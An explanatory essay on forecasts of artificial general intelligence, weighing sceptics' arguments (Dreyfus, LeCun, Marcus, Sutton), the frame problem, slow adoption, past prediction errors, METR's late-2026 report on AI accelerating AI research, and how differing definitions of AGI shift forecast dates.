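Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with general intelligence, although forecasters define it in different ways. Some people who doubt that AGI is near, including Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, believe that no machine can ever have general intelligence. Others think a machine could have it, but that today's language models will never lead to it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds this view and is working on an alternative. Still others expect today's methods to succeed, but only after a decade or more.

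Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't refute the others. If a language model learned a new profession by itself, that would be evidence against LeCun's claim, but Roli and colleagues could still call it a sophisticated imitation. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) draws a similar distinction about the claims of people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Each claim combines a direction, such as AI doing more of the work of building AI, with a speed, and a person can accept the direction but doubt the speed.

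### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, accused researchers of a first-step fallacy, in which they got a program to do something limited, such as play passable chess, and then called it a first step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

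The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed this fallacy first in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She also warned against what McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", names that make a program sound more capable than it is. For example, when researchers call a benchmark a test of reading comprehension, people take a high score to mean that the program understands what it reads.

Dreyfus's argument shows that progress on a narrow task doesn't prove progress towards generality, but it can't show that a particular method is a dead end. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, lower than many trees, yet rockets later reached the moon. To judge whether a method could lead to generality, one has to look at what carries over to other tasks. Deep Blue and AlphaZero support Dreyfus, since each finished program could only play the games it was built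 or trained for. Language models are evidence on the other side, because training on one task, predicting text, made them useful for translation, programming and medical questions.

The most striking new evidence comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library as having "full confidence" in the proof.

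If general intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently, acquiring unfamiliar know-how and learning from experiments are a large part of it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, treats them as separate from intelligence. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he thinks models are kept from surpassing people in every field by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer by a lack of intelligence. He drew this very broad conclusion from models' success in a hard school mathematics competition in late 2024 and their progress in coding and cybersecurity over the next two years.

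Gary Marcus, the psychologist who disputed the claim that AlphaZero learned from a blank slate, called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work for months. Alpöge gives Claude more credit. In the announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he led the way to the right situation and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

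Lean gives mathematics an exact, automatic check that most work lacks. When OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only exploit Lean and artificial training data, with no generality outside such fields. OpenAI had disclosed too little for him to tell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested. That would exclude a shopkeeper's judgement of whether a customer is lying, but would include much of AI research.

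### The frame problem

Early AI researchers hoped to give machines common sense by writing down facts and rules in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this that they called the frame problem. A program that reasons about actions needs rules for what each action changes, but it can't deduce from those rules that everything else stays the same. A robot that wipes the table also needs a rule that wiping leaves the cups in the cupboard where they are. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts about the kitchen, it could need nearly 50,000 such rules.

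Logicians later found ways around this. Ray Reiter's 1991 solution uses one rule for each kind of fact. For example, a cup is on the table after an action if the action put it there, or if it was there before and the action did not remove it. This reduces the 50,000 rules to about 1,000.

The broader problem of deciding which facts are relevant remains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot pulls out the wagon and saves the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot to work out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can label consequences as irrelevant, sits outside the room labelling thousands of them.

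Dreyfus thought that people avoid this problem because they don't start from a list of facts. A lifetime of physical practice lets them see at once what matters in a situation. He doubted that a programmer could write this skill down, and he was probably right about that. Language models instead learned from text which facts usually go together.

In the early 2010s, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of common sense. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the test-taker has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough to answer correctly. By 2019, neural networks were getting about 90 percent of the original questions right. In a 2022 paper, Gary Marcus and several other researchers conceded that the test had been beaten, but they did not conclude that the networks had common sense.

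Long-running agents still sometimes miss what matters. Claudius kept charging for a drink after a customer pointed out that employees could get it free nearby. It had the relevant fact but gave it too little weight. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the frame problem now seems to be more a matter of reliability than a barrier that learning systems can't pass.

### LeCun on text and the physical world

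LeCun thinks that text is too poor a source for learning how the world works. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

The largest language models of the time had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data. This comparison doesn't prove much, because most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth acquire common sense without any visual data.

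More importantly, LeCun thinks that a system that plans needs a world model, a simulator it has learned for itself, and that this model should predict only what matters. When a cup falls off a table, it should predict that the cup will break, but not the position of every shard. In 2025 Meta trained a model of this type, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. The model then used robot arms to move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. This result is promising for his method, but the tasks were short.

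It is harder to show that language models have no world model at all. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same type on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, although the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds. This small network had learned to give good directions without learning the map. But much larger models have since worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and written programs that predict the next screen, so a language model can build a simulator of at least some closed environments.

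LeCun has not changed his mind. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his response to Musk's claim that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived. He pointed out that there were still no "level-5" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person can, even though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

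One person replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair objection by Chollet's standard, which takes experience into account. Another pointed out that driverless taxis already carry customers, but they do so in areas their operators have prepared. LeCun's examples are good evidence that AI is not yet general, but weaker evidence that language models can't contribute to a solution, since two language models got further than dedicated robot models in the RoboColosseum tests.

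### Marcus on generalisation

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases between their training examples but poorly to cases outside them. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A person would have guessed that the rule was to repeat the number. The network had separate weights for each digit of its output, and the last digit had never needed to be 1 during training.

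He concluded that a general system also needs symbols and explicit rules, such as a rule for copying that works whatever the digit is. Transformers use the same weights at every position, which removes the cause of this mistake. But a similar weakness appears in much larger networks, such as KataGo, which learned to defend against one ring of stones but lost to a bigger one.

Marcus now says that the industry has adopted his remedy, combining neural networks with symbols, but doesn't want to admit it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that he counts the ordinary programming companies put around their models as such a combination. The column cites a study that estimated that 98.4 percent of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

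The number of lines doesn't measure how much of the agent's ability comes from its harness. Still, harnesses made a large difference in several of the experiments on games and freelance work, so Marcus has a point. But this makes it harder to use his argument to predict slow progress, because if the missing ingredient was ordinary code, engineers have already been adding it for several years.

Marcus was wrong about at least one forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who foresaw AI's recent success in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". The only error Marcus admits in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) is that he didn't expect high company valuations to last so long. He still thinks the models are too unreliable,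 though he allows that they may be improving. That article is mainly about falling share prices, which are poor evidence of what the models can do.

### No learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience" with David Silver, doubts that language models are the right foundation for general AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. A system that doesn't predict what will happen can't learn when events surprise it, and Sutton thinks such learning has to continue during use. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less pessimistic about language models, but he told Patel a month later that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents can't yet do an employee's job, partly because they don't retain what people teach them.

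Patel himself had made the argument that June. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away when she makes a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has to play after only reading them. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. He thought it might take until 2032 to build an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does.

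Notes are much more useful for office work than for playing an instrument. Companies also release new models every few months, trained partly on earlier failures, and each lesson reaches every copy at once. But between releases, a model still depends on notes to retain what it learns about one customer's business, because training a network during use can damage abilities it already has.

Many optimists accept that current AI is missing something. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that in April Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. By October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. He and Karpathy agree about much of what is missing, so they disagree mostly about how long researchers will need to supply it.

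### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. They treat inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products as separate stages, and a laboratory can speed up the first without speeding up the others. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to replace layouts built around a central steam engine with ones suited to many small motors. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption also has to wait for evidence of safety.

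An optimist can answer that general AI would be a different kind of technology. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system that learned a job as a new employee does would require little reorganisation of the workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of the knowledge needed for a job comes only from doing it, and that real-world experience accumulates slowly. Waymo's gradual expansion from city to city fits their account.

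The evidence since then is mixed. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. He also found that AI was assisting with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. The effects on employment and economic output were still small, as most of them had predicted.

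A capable system can exist before most companies use it, so slow adoption does not mean that AGI is far off. Slow adoption matters most for forecasts that depend on AI learning from widespread use. AI companies can adopt a new model the day they finish it, so many of the forecasts with the shortest timelines begin with the use of AI in AI research.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Herbert Simon's 1957 chess forecast was 30 years too early. He also predicted that year that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. It took 39 years, if one counts the 1996 proof by a program called EQP that settled a 60-year-old question in algebra. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and 61 years later they still could not.

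The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several more. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in 1967 that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, and Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. Among settled predictions, the archive includes only those that failed, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

Sceptics have made wrong predictions too. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue proved him wrong by winning without general intelligence. In 2023 he said that language models had shaken his belief that humanlike AI was very far away. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom,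 who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed it would take ten. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

Driverless cars took longer than their builders promised. Google's Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would experience them within five years, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, but it had none by then. Brin's prediction came true three years late if a service in selected areas counts, and otherwise it has not yet come true.

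AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions by prominent people, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 suggestion that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and the March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the company's own merged code. Amodei's forecast was too early and was not limited to one company, but it was much closer than Hinton's.

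Recent expert forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel he had joined forecast lower scores, but the score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it to remain unproven until 2035.

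The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, has concluded that its median expert probably underestimates progress substantially. That finding rests on benchmarks, whose tasks have clear scores. Since about 2014, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's progress on such tasks but expect it too soon to do whole jobs, such as those of radiologists and drivers. Revenue is an exception, because companies have paid for AI sooner than most forecasters expected. The finding is therefore a good reason to move the panel's long-range forecasts earlier, but it doesn't establish by how much.

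### The METR report and the forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

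The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts after reading the report. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

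Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress to AI. One can reconstruct this figure from METR's. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution alone gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

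Even under the group's most aggressive model in August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. That surprise is a reason to distrust the model, as Eli Lifland and colleagues do, and also to check the measurement, but the redactions prevent such a check. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Lifland's own median was about 2030 before the report. Patel, who had argued that AI's lack of on-the-job learning would delay AGI, also reconsidered after the report.

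Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best sceptical case from recent data. It compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google, while the benchmark-based estimate was 41 times as long. For OpenAI, Naam adjusted the figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools and got 16 minutes, while the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long.

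A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, the agents would close it in about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than this between June and October. Five months is short, though, and researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also cites two economists who find that higher spending explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, less of the acceleration comes from AI improving itself.

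### Different definitions, different dates

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares how several forecasts define AGI. Lee finds that one of the boldest, the prediction of "AGI 2027" in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, gives no definition, so nobody will be able to grade it fairly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered a much more specific question. In Lee's summary, the question defined AGI as outperforming the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs.

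Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has forecasting questions about two kinds of general AI. The "weakly general" system must, among other things, pass a conversation test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old Atari game from less than 100 hours of play. The more demanding question also requires a long conversation with images and sound, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

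| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 | Assumes arrival before 2100; surveyed in April and May |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | As of July |
| Metaculus | AI that also passes the harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 | As of July |
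| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Not stated separately |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |

The same website's users gave forecasts four years apart for two definitions of general AI, which suggests how much a definition can matter. The Institute's condition also matters, because its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is only about 40 percent.

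Hassabis has proposed a different test. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would control for the developers' contribution better than most definitions do, provided nothing written later got into the training data.

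Differences in definition can't explain the largest gap in the table. Lifland and colleagues think an AI that automates all white-collar work may well exist before 2028. If it were cheap enough, it would easily meet the Institute's standard for non-physical work, yet the median expert said 2050. The experts answered before the autumn's results, and some would probably give an earlier date now. The remaining disagreement is about whether automated researchers could quickly produce systems that do everything else. Lifland and colleagues think they could, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that experience will have to be built up slowly in each field.

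Even the Institute's definition measures what a system can do, not how it learned to do it. A company could meet it by collecting training data for one occupation after another until its model outperformed most professionals. If a new occupation then appeared and the model needed another year of data collection and training to learn it, the model would have qualified as AGI under the experts' definition without having general intelligence in the sense of learning new tasks as efficiently as a person.
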